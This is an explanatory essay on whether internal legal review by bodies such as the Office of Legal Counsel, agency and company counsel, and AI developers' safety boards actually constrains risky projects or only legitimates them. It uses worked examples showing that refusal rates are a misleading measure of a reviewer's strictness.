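# When internal legal review constrains risky technology and when it merely legitimates it

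## Who conducts internal legal review and what power it has

In an internal legal review, lawyers working for an organisation assess whether something it proposes to do is lawful. Governments use these reviews before drone strikes and surveillance programmes, armed forces before they buy a new weapon, and companies before they release a product that might hurt somebody. The sponsor is the official or manager who wants the project to go ahead. The reviewer is the lawyer, compliance officer or board that assesses it, and often works for the same boss as the sponsor.

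Internal legal review constrains a project when the project would have gone further, or gone ahead differently, without it. Review legitimates a project when it makes the project easier to defend, or safer for those who carry it out, without changing it. Scholars of the American presidency disagree about how far law restrains it. Hathaway (2021), in *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era*, cites Jack Goldsmith, who argues that little-noticed legal and political limits have made presidents more accountable than ever, and Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who call the legally constrained executive "a historical curiosity". Much of the dispute is about who can dismiss the reviewer and whether the sponsor has to accept the reviewer's answer.

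### From request to decision

Suppose the US Department of Defense wants to put missiles on a surveillance drone and use it to kill the leader of a terrorist group abroad. The sponsor, an official in the department's policy office, would first talk to a lawyer down the corridor. Hathaway, who worked for the department's general counsel in 2014 and 2015, describes lawyers speaking at least daily with the policy officials for their region. These conversations resolved most questions because the law was already settled.

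This one is new. Suppose the State Department's lawyers think the strike is unlawful. The two departments can take their dispute to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding. The steps that follow come from OLC's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), its instructions to its own staff.

A deputy and a staff lawyer first decide whether to answer. They want a concrete question about future conduct, and they generally turn away questions that are abstract, concern past conduct or are about to reach a court. They then ask each department for a memo arguing its side and expect the two departments to reply to each other's memos. A request from the White House counsel or the attorney general needs no such memo, so the most powerful sponsors can start a review without first arguing their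 case in writing.

Then the lawyers research and draft. For the drone, they would ask whether Congress has authorised force against this group, whether the standing presidential order against assassination covers the target, and what facts make the threat imminent. Under what scholars call OLC's best-view standard, they must state what the law most probably requires, even if a clever advocate could argue for more. A second deputy checks the draft, and the head of the office reviews it before it is signed. Drafts usually stay inside the office, though OLC keeps the attorney general's staff and the White House counsel informed and may show an affected agency part of the analysis.

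If the lawyers conclude that the strike would be unlawful, they look for a lawful way to achieve the same goal, which a court would not do. This really changes the project if they narrow the set of targets, but not if they only find a better legal theory for the same strike.

Even with a favourable legal opinion, the proposal to launch the drone still has to pass committees of deputy secretaries and then of cabinet members before it reaches the president and the National Security Council (NSC). The United States faced almost the same choice in 2001, and its lawyers worked it out less formally. In *Charlie Savage and the NSC Lawyers Group*, Bellinger (2015) recalls that the Lawyers Group, an interagency body he chaired, agreed that summer on the legal basis for using an armed Predator drone to kill Osama bin Laden.

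### What each reviewer can do

Some reviewers only advise, and the sponsor may ignore them. The sponsor must consult other reviewers before acting but may still go ahead against their advice. A reviewer with a veto can stop the project until somebody higher up lifts the objection.

| Reviewer | Answers to | Who can dismiss | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Legal Counsel | Attorney general | President, for its head | Opinions bind agencies by custom, but not the president |
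| Agency general counsel | Head of the agency | President, in the major departments | Advises; agency rules may require sign-off |
| Lawyers Group | No single superior; members answer to their own agencies | Each member's own superiors | Advises the NSC; no legal veto |
| Judge advocate (uniformed military lawyer) | Commander or service leadership | Military and civilian superiors, up to the president | Advises; rules require consultation on some matters, such as new weapons |
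| Company general counsel | Chief executive and board | Chief executive or board | Advises; company rules may require sign-off |
| Compliance officer | Chief executive or general counsel, often with access to a board committee | Management, sometimes only with the board's consent | Company procedures require consultation; some allow a hold |
| AI developer's policy or safety board | Senior management, sometimes a board committee | Management | Usually recommends; any veto rests on the company's own rules |

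OLC comes closest to having a veto, but *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps, 2025) found no firm statutory basis for treating its opinions as binding. The Judiciary Act of 1789 told the attorney general to give "advice and opinion", and as late as 1882 Attorney General Benjamin Brewster described an opinion of his office as only advisory. In 1918 President Wilson ordered departments to treat the attorney general's opinions as binding. In 1979 President Carter also required agencies whose heads he could remove to bring their legal disputes to the attorney general before going to court. OLC now claims that its "controlling advice" is equally binding, and its lawyers may give that advice by email or in conversation.

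An OLC refusal therefore stops an agency only as long as the president lets it stand, and the president may not ask OLC at all. The Office of Legal Counsel states on its website that it reviews every proposed executive order for form and legality. In *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, a February 2025 essay in Executive Functions, Goldsmith argued that the second Trump administration had stopped using it that way. His evidence was partly indirect: the uneven quality of the orders, an order on birthright citizenship that contradicted an earlier OLC opinion, and what several people had told him. That month an executive order from the White House (2025) made the legal opinions of the president and attorney general "controlling on all employees". Goldsmith accepted that presidents had long held this power in principle, but objected that the president now seemed to use it without first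 hearing from lawyers who had some detachment. OLC has kept publishing opinions, into November 2026, including one on a proposed military operation in Venezuela, but a list of titles doesn't show how often the White House acts without asking.

Agency general counsels are involved early, so they can reshape a plan before anyone has staked a reputation on it. But they learn what their policy colleagues want while they work out what the law allows, and Justice Department interpretations bind them whatever they conclude. Hathaway puts the Defense Department's legal staff at about 10,000 lawyers, of whom roughly eighty work in the general counsel's office.

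President George H.W. Bush created the Lawyers Group to review certain intelligence matters. It came to include the general counsels of the Defense Department and the CIA, the State Department's legal adviser, the head of OLC and the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The NSC's legal adviser chairs it. Under Obama, according to Just Security, that adviser was also a deputy White House counsel. The group worked by consensus under Obama, so in theory one objection could halt a proposal. Hathaway thinks this also discouraged objections, because nobody wanted to be the one who left the president without an answer.

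The Lawyers Group typically produced a "non-paper" of a few pages, unsigned and often undated, with a handful of citations. No individual lawyer had to take responsibility for it. The group also never adopted a written best-view standard, so hard questions that administrations moved there from OLC were subject to looser rules. Hathaway writes that the group considered almost every important new question of national security law in those years. Bellinger names the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden as a large exception, because the White House excluded both OLC and the State Department's legal adviser from its legal review. He adds that when the group met but could not reach consensus, cabinet members could express a different view on the advice of their own general counsels.

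Federal statutes forbid Defense Department officials to interfere with judge advocates' independent legal advice, a protection their civilian counterparts lack. The statutes do not guarantee judge advocates' jobs, however. Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, calling them "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief" (Defense One, 2026).

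In March 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to divide their legal work between uniformed and civilian lawyers, with 45 days for the assessment and six months for the changes (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The stated aim, in the Department of Defense's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions*, was to concentrate scarce lawyers on military operations. Under the plan, judge advocates keep operational law and the law of armed conflict, according to Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026). Those fields matter most for weapons and targeting. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reported that current and former judge advocates still feared a loss of legal oversight. Their fear is reasonable after the firings, though it is more about how freely the remaining lawyers will speak than about which subjects they cover. In July, Rutledge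 (2026) reported in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was leaving nearly a year before the end of his term. Widmar gave family reasons, and his departure alone is not evidence of pressure.

A general counsel's client is the company, not the manager who asks for advice. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows of a serious violation likely to cause the company substantial harm must ordinarily report it up the hierarchy, if necessary to the board. This duty does not give the lawyer a right to block the conduct, and a chief executive who dislikes the report usually has a large say in the lawyer's pay and tenure. Compliance officers, who run the training, checks and approvals meant to keep employees within the law, depend even more on company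 procedures for their authority.

The policy and safety boards of AI developers are newer, and many of their members are not lawyers. Their powers come mostly from the company's safety framework, its published rules on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it must have before release or internal use. Management wrote those rules and can change them where no statute fixes them.

### Legal, policy, ethical and safety review

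Organisations often run several kinds of review together. For the drone, legal review covers whether the law permits the strike, and policy review covers whether the strike serves the government's aims and whether its drawbacks are acceptable. Ethical review covers whether killing this person in this way would be right, supposing it were lawful and useful. Safety review covers how often the missile misses, whether the operators might mistake a farmer for the target, and how bad the worst failure would be.

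The same people may handle both legal and policy questions. The Lawyers Group sometimes decided matters of pure legal policy, such as what position the United States would take before the UN Committee Against Torture. Goldsmith quotes former Attorney General Elliot Richardson, who thought that legal advice to a president needs "to have the political dimension clearly in view". This makes sense because a lawyer who understands the aim can suggest another way to achieve it. But the sponsor can then announce that "the lawyers cleared it", and listeners may assume that someone with the right training judged the project wise or safe, when nobody did. In a company, legal and policy review often mix at a single launch meeting, where counsel, policy staff and engineers all sign the same form.

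### Privilege and secrecy

Attorney-client privilege allows a client to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer, made to get legal advice, even from a court. The privilege belongs to the client, so a company may waive it when disclosure suits the company, but a company lawyer who has advised against a product generally cannot publish that advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the protection can extend to what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. It does not cover the underlying facts or advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. It also does not cover purely business or engineering advice, which gives companies a reason to route an awkward safety inquiry through the legal department.

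Government lawyers can also invoke a privilege for internal deliberations, and much national security work is classified. OLC starts from a presumption that it should publish its significant opinions, but it makes an exception for confidential advice, giving the example of a proposal that it finds unlawful and the agency then drops. OLC argues that if such advice routinely became public, officials would stop seeking it early, when it is most useful. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2017) dismissed as "extraordinary" the argument that freedom-of-information law requires OLC to publish all its formal opinions. Clarke and Epps cite an estimate that roughly 60 per cent of OLC's formal opinions are public.

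OLC's argument is plausible. Because some of its most effective refusals leave no public trace, published opinions are a poor guide to how often the office says no. Secrecy hides weak approvals just as well. Hathaway adds that forced disclosure can backfire. She thinks agencies probably grew warier of requesting formal opinions after a court made the government release its memo on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen whom the government accused of terrorism. The Lawyers Group's short, unsigned non-papers were harder for outsiders to obtain.

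### Why courts and legislatures seldom step in

Hathaway's central claim is that national security lawyers in the US government, unlike most lawyers, rarely have to worry that a judge will reject their advice. Courts usually dismiss national security cases without deciding whether the government broke the law, finding either that the plaintiff lacks standing (a personal injury that a court can remedy) or that the question belongs to the elected branches. Members of Congress have sued eight times to make presidents obey the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 statute that limits military action without congressional approval, and judges dismissed all eight suits.

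The courts do rule on detention and surveillance, and Hathaway accepts that her argument is weaker there. In 2009 the Obama administration told the courts that Congress's 2001 authorisation of force allowed it to detain people who were part of, or substantially supported, the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces. Judges largely agreed, and Congress later adopted nearly the same words for detention. But executive-branch lawyers then used this definition to decide whom the military could kill, a use that neither judges nor legislators had approved. When al-Aulaqi's father challenged the targeting of his son, a court dismissed the case without ruling on the merits.

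Congress could write clearer law, but a president can veto it, and members have little to gain from a recorded vote on a war. By Hathaway's count, only 18 of 100 senators and 57 of 435 representatives at the end of 2020 had been in office in 2002, when Congress last authorised a war. In 2014 President Obama began strikes on the Islamic State and sent Congress seven reports that cited no existing statute. As the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit approached, his administration announced that the old authorisations covered the campaign. Members of both parties protested and held hearings, but Congress passed no new authorisation.

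Allies can refuse to cooperate with an operation they think illegal, though they seldom do, and journalists and their sources risk prosecution if they publish classified reasoning. That leaves the executive's own lawyers to make the first and usually the final judgment on legality. Each new opinion relies on earlier ones that no outsider tested, and Hathaway compares the result to the birds of the Galapagos, which diverged from their mainland relatives over long isolation. She objects that the system depends so heavily on the lawyers' good faith, though she does not accuse them of acting in bad faith.

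Companies have less of this insulation. A regulator can bring a case or an injured customer can sue, and a judge may then reject the general counsel's reading of the law. By then, however, the product has usually been on the market for years.

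## How to tell constraint from legitimation

Courts seldom examine an internal legal review soon enough to matter, so outsiders have to judge whether it constrained anything. That depends on what the sponsor would have done without the review, which nobody can observe. Pearlstein's *Lawyering the Presidency* calls the debate about how well executive-branch lawyers work as a check "wholly unsettled". One reason is that scholars mean different things by "check".

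### Definitions

Suppose an interior ministry wants street cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a list of wanted people. Without legal review, it would put cameras on 500 streets and also film political demonstrations. Its general counsel objects to filming demonstrations, and the ministry drops that part. The review has constrained the project, because the ministry does less than it otherwise would have. The minister then tells parliament that her lawyers approved the cameras on the 500 streets. She would have installed those anyway, so the review merely legitimated that part of the project, making it easier to defend without changing it.

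One review can therefore both constrain a plan and legitimate it, and each effect often strengthens the other. The minister's assurance that her lawyers reviewed the plan is more convincing because they made her give something up.

Constraint in this sense isn't always good. A lawyer who misreads the law and blocks a lawful, useful system has also constrained it. Legitimation can have large effects even though it doesn't change the content of a project. A nervous minister may install the cameras only because she can cite an approval, in which case the review helped bring about the installation.

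A rubber stamp is a reviewer who habitually approves nearly every proposal, whatever its merits. A strict reviewer will also approve nearly every proposal if her colleagues send her only sound ones. To tell her from a rubber stamp, one has to know what she would do with a bad proposal.

### Whether the law made the difference

A review may stop a project for reasons that have little to do with law. A ministry's lawyer might dislike the minister, or worry about press coverage. In *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, Bradley and Morrison (2013) argue that law itself constrains a president when it "exerts some force on decisionmaking because of its status as law". It need not settle every decision, but it must be capable of settling some. If officials set a rule aside every time it conflicts with policy or politics, the rule does not constrain them.

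Bradley and Morrison admit that this test is easy to pass. A law would pass even if it changed the decision only when the other arguments for and against a project were nearly equal.

Let B be the net benefit a sponsor expects from a project, before counting any cost that comes from its being unlawful, and let c be that legal cost. If B is negative, the sponsor drops the project regardless of the law. If B is greater than c, the sponsor goes ahead and breaks the law, even though the legal cost counted against the project. The law changes the decision only when B is between zero and c, because the sponsor then drops a project it would otherwise have pursued. Bradley and Morrison's test is roughly whether c is ever above zero. They leave the size of c, which determines how often the law changes a decision, to empirical research.

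An outsider can see whether the project went ahead but not B or c. A project that the sponsor dropped for lack of money looks like one dropped for fear of the law, which Bradley and Morrison call observational equivalence. Their example is the 2011 dispute over the legal limit on federal borrowing. Congress was slow to raise the limit, and some scholars urged President Obama to exceed it on his own authority. He declined, saying that his lawyers were "not persuaded that that is a winning argument". The law may have decided it, but Obama may also have feared that borrowing without Congress would frighten the bond markets, and he might have declined for that reason alone.

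Even then the law may have played a part, because investors would have worried partly about whether the new bonds were legal. Bradley and Morrison therefore don't try to separate law cleanly from prudence or politics. They count the law as a constraint when an official obeys it because he thinks it deserves obedience. They also count it when he obeys as Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" would, caring only about consequences, provided that somebody would punish the act more severely because it was illegal. If voters would be just as angry about a lawful version of the same act, the law adds no constraint.

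The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that it adds much. In *When and How (If at All) Does Law Constrain Official Action?* (2010), he hypothesizes that officials rarely obey the law just because it is the law. He also suspects that they seldom suffer politically for illegal acts if their constituents like the substance of those acts. He had already argued in *Ambivalence About the Law* (2007) that voters rarely punish lawbreaking for ends they think good. If he is right, c is close to zero for any popular project.

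Bradley and Morrison have a partial answer, borrowed from other work by Schauer. Breaking the law may make failure more damaging politically. A president who starts an unauthorised war and wins it quickly may face no consequences, while one who gets stuck gives his opponents a second reason to attack him. Officials would then want better odds of success before they broke the law, which would be a real constraint even on those who care about the law only for its consequences to them. Bradley and Morrison say only that this is conceivable, and they suggest opinion polls as one way to test it.

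They also suggest looking for legal objections from people who don't oppose the policy. In 2002 President George W. Bush was vague about the form of a planned nuclear arms agreement with Russia. The senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee insisted that he submit it to the Senate. He did, and the Senate approved it by 95 votes to 0. Dislike of the agreement can't explain the two senators' insistence. They may have cared more about the Senate's power than about the Constitution, but that power rested on a legal claim.

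### Four versions of the camera scheme

The definitions are easier to test on the ministry's cameras, where one can stipulate what everybody wanted.

If the official in charge of the camera scheme shelves it before the general counsel sees it, the counsel's files will contain nothing about it, whatever her reason. If she shelved it because she heard that the counsel had turned down something similar last year, and she would otherwise have gone ahead, the review constrained the project. If she shelved it because she read the privacy statute herself, the law constrained her, and the review didn't. If the cameras simply cost too much, neither the law nor the review stopped the project.

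In another version, the counsel approves the cameras on condition that the ministry deletes the images after 24 hours and does not film demonstrations. The ministry's servers could hold only a day's images anyway, so the deletion rule changes nothing. The rule on demonstrations changes the project only if the ministry had planned to film them and the camera operators obey. Eric Posner (2012), in *Deference to the Executive*, similarly points out that a "no" from OLC may block an important policy or may only require the White House to change minor details. He notes that OLC's early opinions on interrogating terrorism suspects ruled out certain techniques, but he isn't sure that officials minded, since they could still pursue their broader aim of coercive interrogation.

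The minister might also want the lawyers to say no. She has promised the police their cameras but privately expects the technology to misidentify people and embarrass her, so she sends the plan for review. If the counsel approves it, the review has legitimated the cameras without constraining anything, and she has lost her excuse for stopping them.

A refusal by the counsel would have constrained the project but hardly the minister. Posner observes that a president who can't settle a quarrel among his advisers may welcome the chance to say "sorry, my hands are tied". Such refusals are poor evidence that lawyers can resist a determined sponsor. They do suggest that law has some force, because the excuse works only on people who accept a legal objection as a reason to stop.

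In the last case, the counsel refuses to approve the scheme, but the minister goes ahead, relying on a more favourable opinion from the police force's own lawyers. If she installs every camera as planned, the counsel's review has neither constrained nor legitimated the scheme, and may well have made it harder to defend if the refusal leaks. If she cuts the scheme from 500 streets to 100 to calm her critics, the refusal has constrained it.

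Something like this reportedly happened during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, when the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit expired without approval from Congress. Morrison (2011), in *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel*, discusses press reports that OLC thought the campaign amounted to "hostilities", which would have made the limit apply. According to those reports, President Obama preferred the State Department legal adviser's more favourable view and continued the campaign. Morrison was not yet confident that the reports were complete.

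Bradley and Morrison later argued that the law may have had some effect even here, because the administration produced a detailed legal defence and tied it to particular features of the campaign, such as the absence of ground troops. But a legal defence that leaves a campaign unchanged only legitimates it. The law constrained officials only if they kept the campaign small so that their lawyers could go on defending it, and their public arguments don't show whether they did.

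### What a refusal rate can show

The share of proposals that a reviewer turns down looks like an obvious measure of strictness. An invented example shows why it can mislead.

If sponsors submit 100 proposals and 20 are unlawful, a proposal picked at random before review has an 80 per cent chance of being lawful. A strict reviewer passes the 80 lawful proposals and 2 unlawful ones. A proposal she approves has an 80/82, or about 98 per cent, chance of being lawful, so her approval is informative. A lax reviewer passes the 80 lawful proposals and 18 unlawful ones. A proposal he approves has an 80/98, or about 82 per cent, chance of being lawful, which is barely higher than before the review.

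Refusal rates distinguish the lax reviewer from his strict colleague only until sponsors learn what to expect. At first, the lax reviewer refuses 2 proposals and the strict one refuses 18. Sponsors who expect strictness then withdraw 18 unlawful proposals and submit the other 82 of their 100. The strict reviewer now refuses only the 2 unlawful ones that remain, as many as the lax reviewer, whose sponsors have little reason to withdraw anything.

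| Reviewer | Submitted | Refused | Refusal rate | Unlawful proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no withdrawals | 100 | 18 | 18% | 2 |
| Strict, after sponsors withdraw 18 | 82 | 2 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Lax | 100 | 2 | 2% | 18 |

Once sponsors have adjusted, the two reviewers' records look almost identical, even though the lax reviewer has let through 18 unlawful projects and the strict one none. A low refusal rate alone therefore can't show whether a review constrains projects or merely legitimates them.

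A high refusal rate doesn't prove much either. Suppose a reviewer refuses 20 of the original 100 proposals by drawing lots. On average, he refuses 16 lawful proposals and 4 unlawful ones, so 64 of the 80 he approves are lawful. That is 80 per cent, the same share as before the review. His approval is therefore even weaker evidence that a proposal is lawful than the lax reviewer's, although he refuses ten times as many.

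Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar, regards OLC as a rubber stamp. Posner writes that Ackerman is right if the office never or rarely refuses, but this overlooks the effect of withdrawals. The conclusion follows only if sponsors would bring the same proposals to a strict office as to a lax one. Morrison's count, which Posner cites, found that 13 per cent of written OLC opinions went against the president's position, but defenders of OLC can't conclude from that figure alone that the office is strict.

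Real cases are also harder than the example, because the investigator doesn't know in advance which 20 proposals are unlawful. Lawyers often disagree in good faith, and Bradley and Morrison decline to call an act illegal when the legal dispute is genuine and reasonable. Anyone who audits a reviewer has to work through the legal questions again.

### Why approval depends on the power to refuse

Organisations have a selfish reason to keep a reviewer who sometimes refuses. The constitutional scholar Charles Black made the basic argument about the US Supreme Court in 1960. He thought the Court's main function was to satisfy people that their government was staying within its powers, and that it could do this only if it could also strike laws down. "The power to validate is the power to invalidate," he wrote, in a passage that Wellington (1986) quotes with admiration in *Revisiting The People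 and the Court*. If the Court could not strike laws down, or the public stopped believing the justices would do so, its approval would no longer reassure people.

With the numbers above, the strict reviewer's approval raises an outsider's confidence from 80 per cent to 98, and the lax reviewer's raises it to 82. Approval from a reviewer who could never refuse would leave it at 80.

Morrison applies similar reasoning to OLC. The White House gains from the office's approvals because OLC is known for giving its best view of the law, and because presidents almost never overrule it. If a president overruled it routinely, observers would suspect that he cited OLC only when it agreed with him. The office would probably change too, because its clients would have less reason to consult it and its lawyers would tilt their answers towards what the president wanted in order to stay relevant. A president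 who understands this has a reason to accept an occasional refusal.

Posner accepts much of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines surveillance policies arranged in a line from clearly lawful to clearly unlawful. OLC's opinion won't change anybody's mind about the policies at either end. Near the middle, Congress may mistake a barely legal policy for a barely illegal one, or the reverse. A credible approval removes the mistaken opposition to the barely legal policy, so the president can carry it out. But a refusal would stiffen opposition to the barely illegal one, so the president will consult OLC only if he expects to gain on average.

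Posner compares this to a loan. A borrower accepts that a court will make him repay, because otherwise nobody would lend to him, and Posner thinks it would be strange to call contract law a constraint on people who enter contracts willingly. He concludes that OLC enables presidents and can't constrain them.

Posner's comparison with a loan doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A court will still force a reluctant borrower to repay, however much he gained from the loan. Bradley and Morrison distinguish OLC's effect on presidential power as a whole, which may be impossible to judge, from the effect of law on a particular decision. The office could extend a president's power over eight years and still stop an unlawful programme during that time. The particular decision matters most to the people the programme would affect. Posner's argument also depends on OLC sometimes refusing, because its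 approvals would otherwise be worthless to the president.

Posner does identify a way for the president to get the benefit of OLC review with less constraint. OLC tends to give its advice orally first and to write it down only if it is favourable or the president agrees. If this worked perfectly, Congress would see approvals of barely legal policies and hear nothing about barely illegal ones. Posner doesn't think it works perfectly, because an office that never refused in public would lose its credibility, and Congress becomes suspicious when the White House can't produce the kind of opinion it usually has. But a missing opinion may also mean that nobody asked for one, so Congress can't be sure that OLC refused, which helps the president.

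A more general objection to Black's argument is that approval reassures people as long as they believe the reviewer could have refused, and they may be wrong. In June 2011 a post on the constitutional law blog Balkinization (2011) presumed that Obama was ignoring the War Powers Resolution on the advice of OLC and the White House counsel. It accused them of giving a green light, at best, "on the slimmest of legal reasons". But according to the press reports that Morrison discusses, OLC had refused. If a specialist critic can mistake a refusal for an approval, ordinary voters are unlikely to do better.

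Mistakes in the other direction help lax reviewers. Suppose an outsider knows that one of the two reviewers in the example is strict and the other lax, but not which is which. Before any withdrawals, the two reviewers approve 180 proposals, of which 160 are lawful, so she should put the chance that any approved proposal is lawful at about 89 per cent. That is seven percentage points too high for the lax reviewer and nine too low for the strict one.

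The argument from credibility therefore holds in the long run, but it offers only weak protection in the short run. Morrison appeals to the long-run interests of the White House as an institution, which a president with two years left in office may not share. He can press a respected office for a bad approval and use it before anybody finds out, and his successors will bear most of the damage to the office's reputation. A secret approval may not need public trust at all if its purpose is to reassure the staff who have to carry out the project, because only they have to be convinced.

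### Evidence that would separate strict reviewers from lax ones

Drafts are probably the best evidence. If the ministry drops a plan to film demonstrations from its proposal the day after the counsel objects to it, the review very likely caused the change. If the counsel's answer changes from "unlawful" to "lawful" between drafts of the legal opinion, after a call from the minister's office and with no new facts or arguments, he has probably given way to pressure. Sponsors can manipulate drafts, however. A ministry that wants 500 cameras may ask for 1,000 so that it has something to concede.

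Withdrawn proposals, which Bradley and Morrison call "nonevents", would be just as informative but are much harder to find. Officials don't usually explain why they did not do something, and when they do, their explanations may be self-serving. An investigator could look for traces outside the legal department, such as a budget line or a supplier's quote for a project that was dropped soon after its sponsor spoke to a lawyer. If several shelved schemes come back within months of a strict counsel's departure, she probably kept them from going ahead.

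To tell whether a legal review's conditions constrained a project, an investigator has to compare them with what the sponsor had already planned, and then check whether anybody followed them. A single condition that made the sponsor give up something it wanted is better evidence of constraint than ten that repeat existing practice.

Later court rulings are useful evidence because they come from outside the organisation. A reviewer whose approvals keep losing in court is probably lax. But according to *Transparency in OLC Statutory Interpretation*, only a small minority of executive-branch interpretations ever reach a court, and these are not a fair sample because people tend to sue over the most contested projects. Judges also see only what went ahead, so their rulings can't reveal proposals that were never made because the reviewer was strict.

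When a reviewer publishes an opinion, readers can at least check whether it answers the best opposing arguments. In April 2026 OLC concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property, is unconstitutional. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* (2026) replied that presidents had traditionally complied with the Act without serious objection, and that hardly any commentator had questioned it. Point of Order's *OLC’s Attack on the Presidential Records Act is Not Worth a Fig Leaf* (2026) examined a list of historical precedents behind OLC's claim. Executive-branch lawyers first drew up the list in the 1940s and 1950s to defend the president's control of information, and later lawyers reused it in disputes over executive privilege and whether Congress may sue to enforce subpoenas. Executive Functions' *OLC’s Strange Opinion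 on Private Advisers* criticised another OLC opinion, on whether a president may keep private citizens' advice confidential, for omitting contrary precedents.

These are opponents' readings of single opinions, and a sincere lawyer can write a bad opinion. It would be more telling to compare the same office's opinions on questions the president cared about with those on questions he didn't. If the office omits contrary precedents only when the president cares about the answer, it is probably working backwards from the result he wants.

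## How often executive-branch lawyers refuse

The best-known figure on how often US government lawyers refuse the president comes from a dispute between two law professors. In his book *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), Bruce Ackerman of Yale argued that the country could no longer rely on OLC or the White House counsel's office to tell a president he was breaking the law. Trevor Morrison of Columbia, who had worked in the Clinton and Obama administrations, replied in a long review. *Trevor Morrison on Bruce Ackerman* (Wittes, 2011) called the review "rather devastating". For it, Morrison counted how often OLC had said yes.

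### Counting the published opinions

According to Posner, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) approved the president's position in 79 per cent of the written opinions that Morrison counted, gave a mixed answer in 8 per cent and went against the president in 13 per cent. Morrison could count only the opinions that OLC had chosen to publish. According to an archived OLC page, the office's website carries those it "has determined are appropriate for publication".

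In his 2011 reply, *Lost Inside the Beltway*, Ackerman accepted the 13 per cent figure but thought it would probably have fallen into single digits if Morrison had been able to include the unpublished opinions. Those typically concern national security, where Ackerman was almost certain that OLC defers more to the White House.

By a rough calculation, secret opinions would have to be much more deferential than published ones to bring OLC's overall refusal rate below 10 per cent. If the estimate that about 60 per cent of OLC's formal opinions are public also holds for opinions given to the White House, published refusals make up 7.8 per cent of the total (0.6 × 13). OLC would then have to refuse in fewer than 5.5 per cent of the secret opinions, less than half the published rate (7.8 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 10). Ackerman could be right, but the secret opinions probably also include refusals that OLC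 kept confidential because the agency then dropped its plan. If a quarter of the secret opinions were refusals, the overall rate would be about 18 per cent.

Much of OLC's advice never becomes a written opinion. Morrison points out that the office usually gives bad news orally, so the written record overstates how often it approves. Ackerman grants that OLC's lawyers sometimes talk the White House out of a doubtful idea, but he doesn't expect this to work when a president badly wants something, because the White House will either press OLC for written approval or ask its own counsel instead. He therefore thinks 13 per cent overstates OLC's resistance, while Morrison thinks it leaves out much of the office's influence. Neither can prove his view, because the oral advice was not recorded.

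*The Partiality Norm*, a note in the Cornell Law Review, comes closer to comparing questions the president cares about with questions he doesn't. It covers 123 opinions advising presidents and 79 advising agencies. OLC approved the vast majority of the presidents' proposals but only half of the agencies'. The gap appeared with or without a national crisis, and neither the president's broader authority over foreign affairs nor the agencies' narrower statutory powers explained it.

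Chance is unlikely to explain the gap either. If the 79 agency opinions were a random sample, the margin of error around one half would be about 11 percentage points. But the gap may have an innocent cause. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) says the requests it receives typically concern especially complex questions or ones on which agencies disagree. When two agencies disagree, one has to lose, so even an impartial office would reject about half of their positions. The White House also has its own lawyers, who can drop the worst ideas before OLC sees them.

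Court rulings are better evidence of OLC's deference to presidents than its approval rates alone. When someone challenged an action that OLC had reviewed, judges overturned presidents' actions at a much higher rate than agencies' actions. If White House lawyers had already screened out the weak proposals, presidents' actions should have done better in court. The difference suggests that OLC lets weaker proposals through when they come from the president. It isn't conclusive, because presidential actions may attract more determined opponents and raise harder legal questions, and few OLC opinions lead to a court ruling of any kind.

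The wording of OLC opinions also differs significantly between Republican and Democratic administrations, according to a machine-learning analysis of 12,879 pages of opinions from 1934 to 2022. Lawyers in Republican administrations more often used language associated with broad presidential power. This difference doesn't show how often either party's lawyers refused, and part of it may exist because different presidents ask different questions. But the gap has grown only a little in recent years, even as American politics has become more polarised, which is some evidence against the view that OLC simply follows the politics of the day.

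### Ackerman and Morrison on OLC under pressure

Ackerman rests his case on extreme episodes rather than averages. He compares his method to the Federal Reserve's stress tests of banks, which aim to reduce the risk of another crisis, not to judge how well a bank serves its customers in a normal year. He counts three outbreaks of presidential illegality in forty years: Watergate, the Iran-Contra affair and the interrogation of terrorism suspects under George W. Bush, which OLC approved. An office could refuse 13 per cent of the time and still give way whenever a president was determined enough. Ackerman doesn't claim that OLC always gives way, and his book lists several of the refusals that Morrison cites.

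Ackerman's main worry is about who works at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Until President Carter changed the practice, only the head of OLC and one deputy were political appointees, and long-serving government lawyers held the other posts. In recent administrations, political appointees have generally held all the leading positions. Most of the other lawyers are young and leave within two or three years, so only two or three senior counsel remember how the office dealt with earlier presidents. Ackerman therefore questions whether enough experienced lawyers remain to maintain the traditions that Morrison relies on heavily.

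White House lawyers can also lobby OLC by phone, whereas agencies in a dispute send it written arguments. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, recalled long calls from her time in the White House counsel's office in which she tried to change the mind of Walter Dellinger, then head of OLC. Ackerman fears that a more aggressive White House lawyer could use such calls to browbeat a weaker head of the office.

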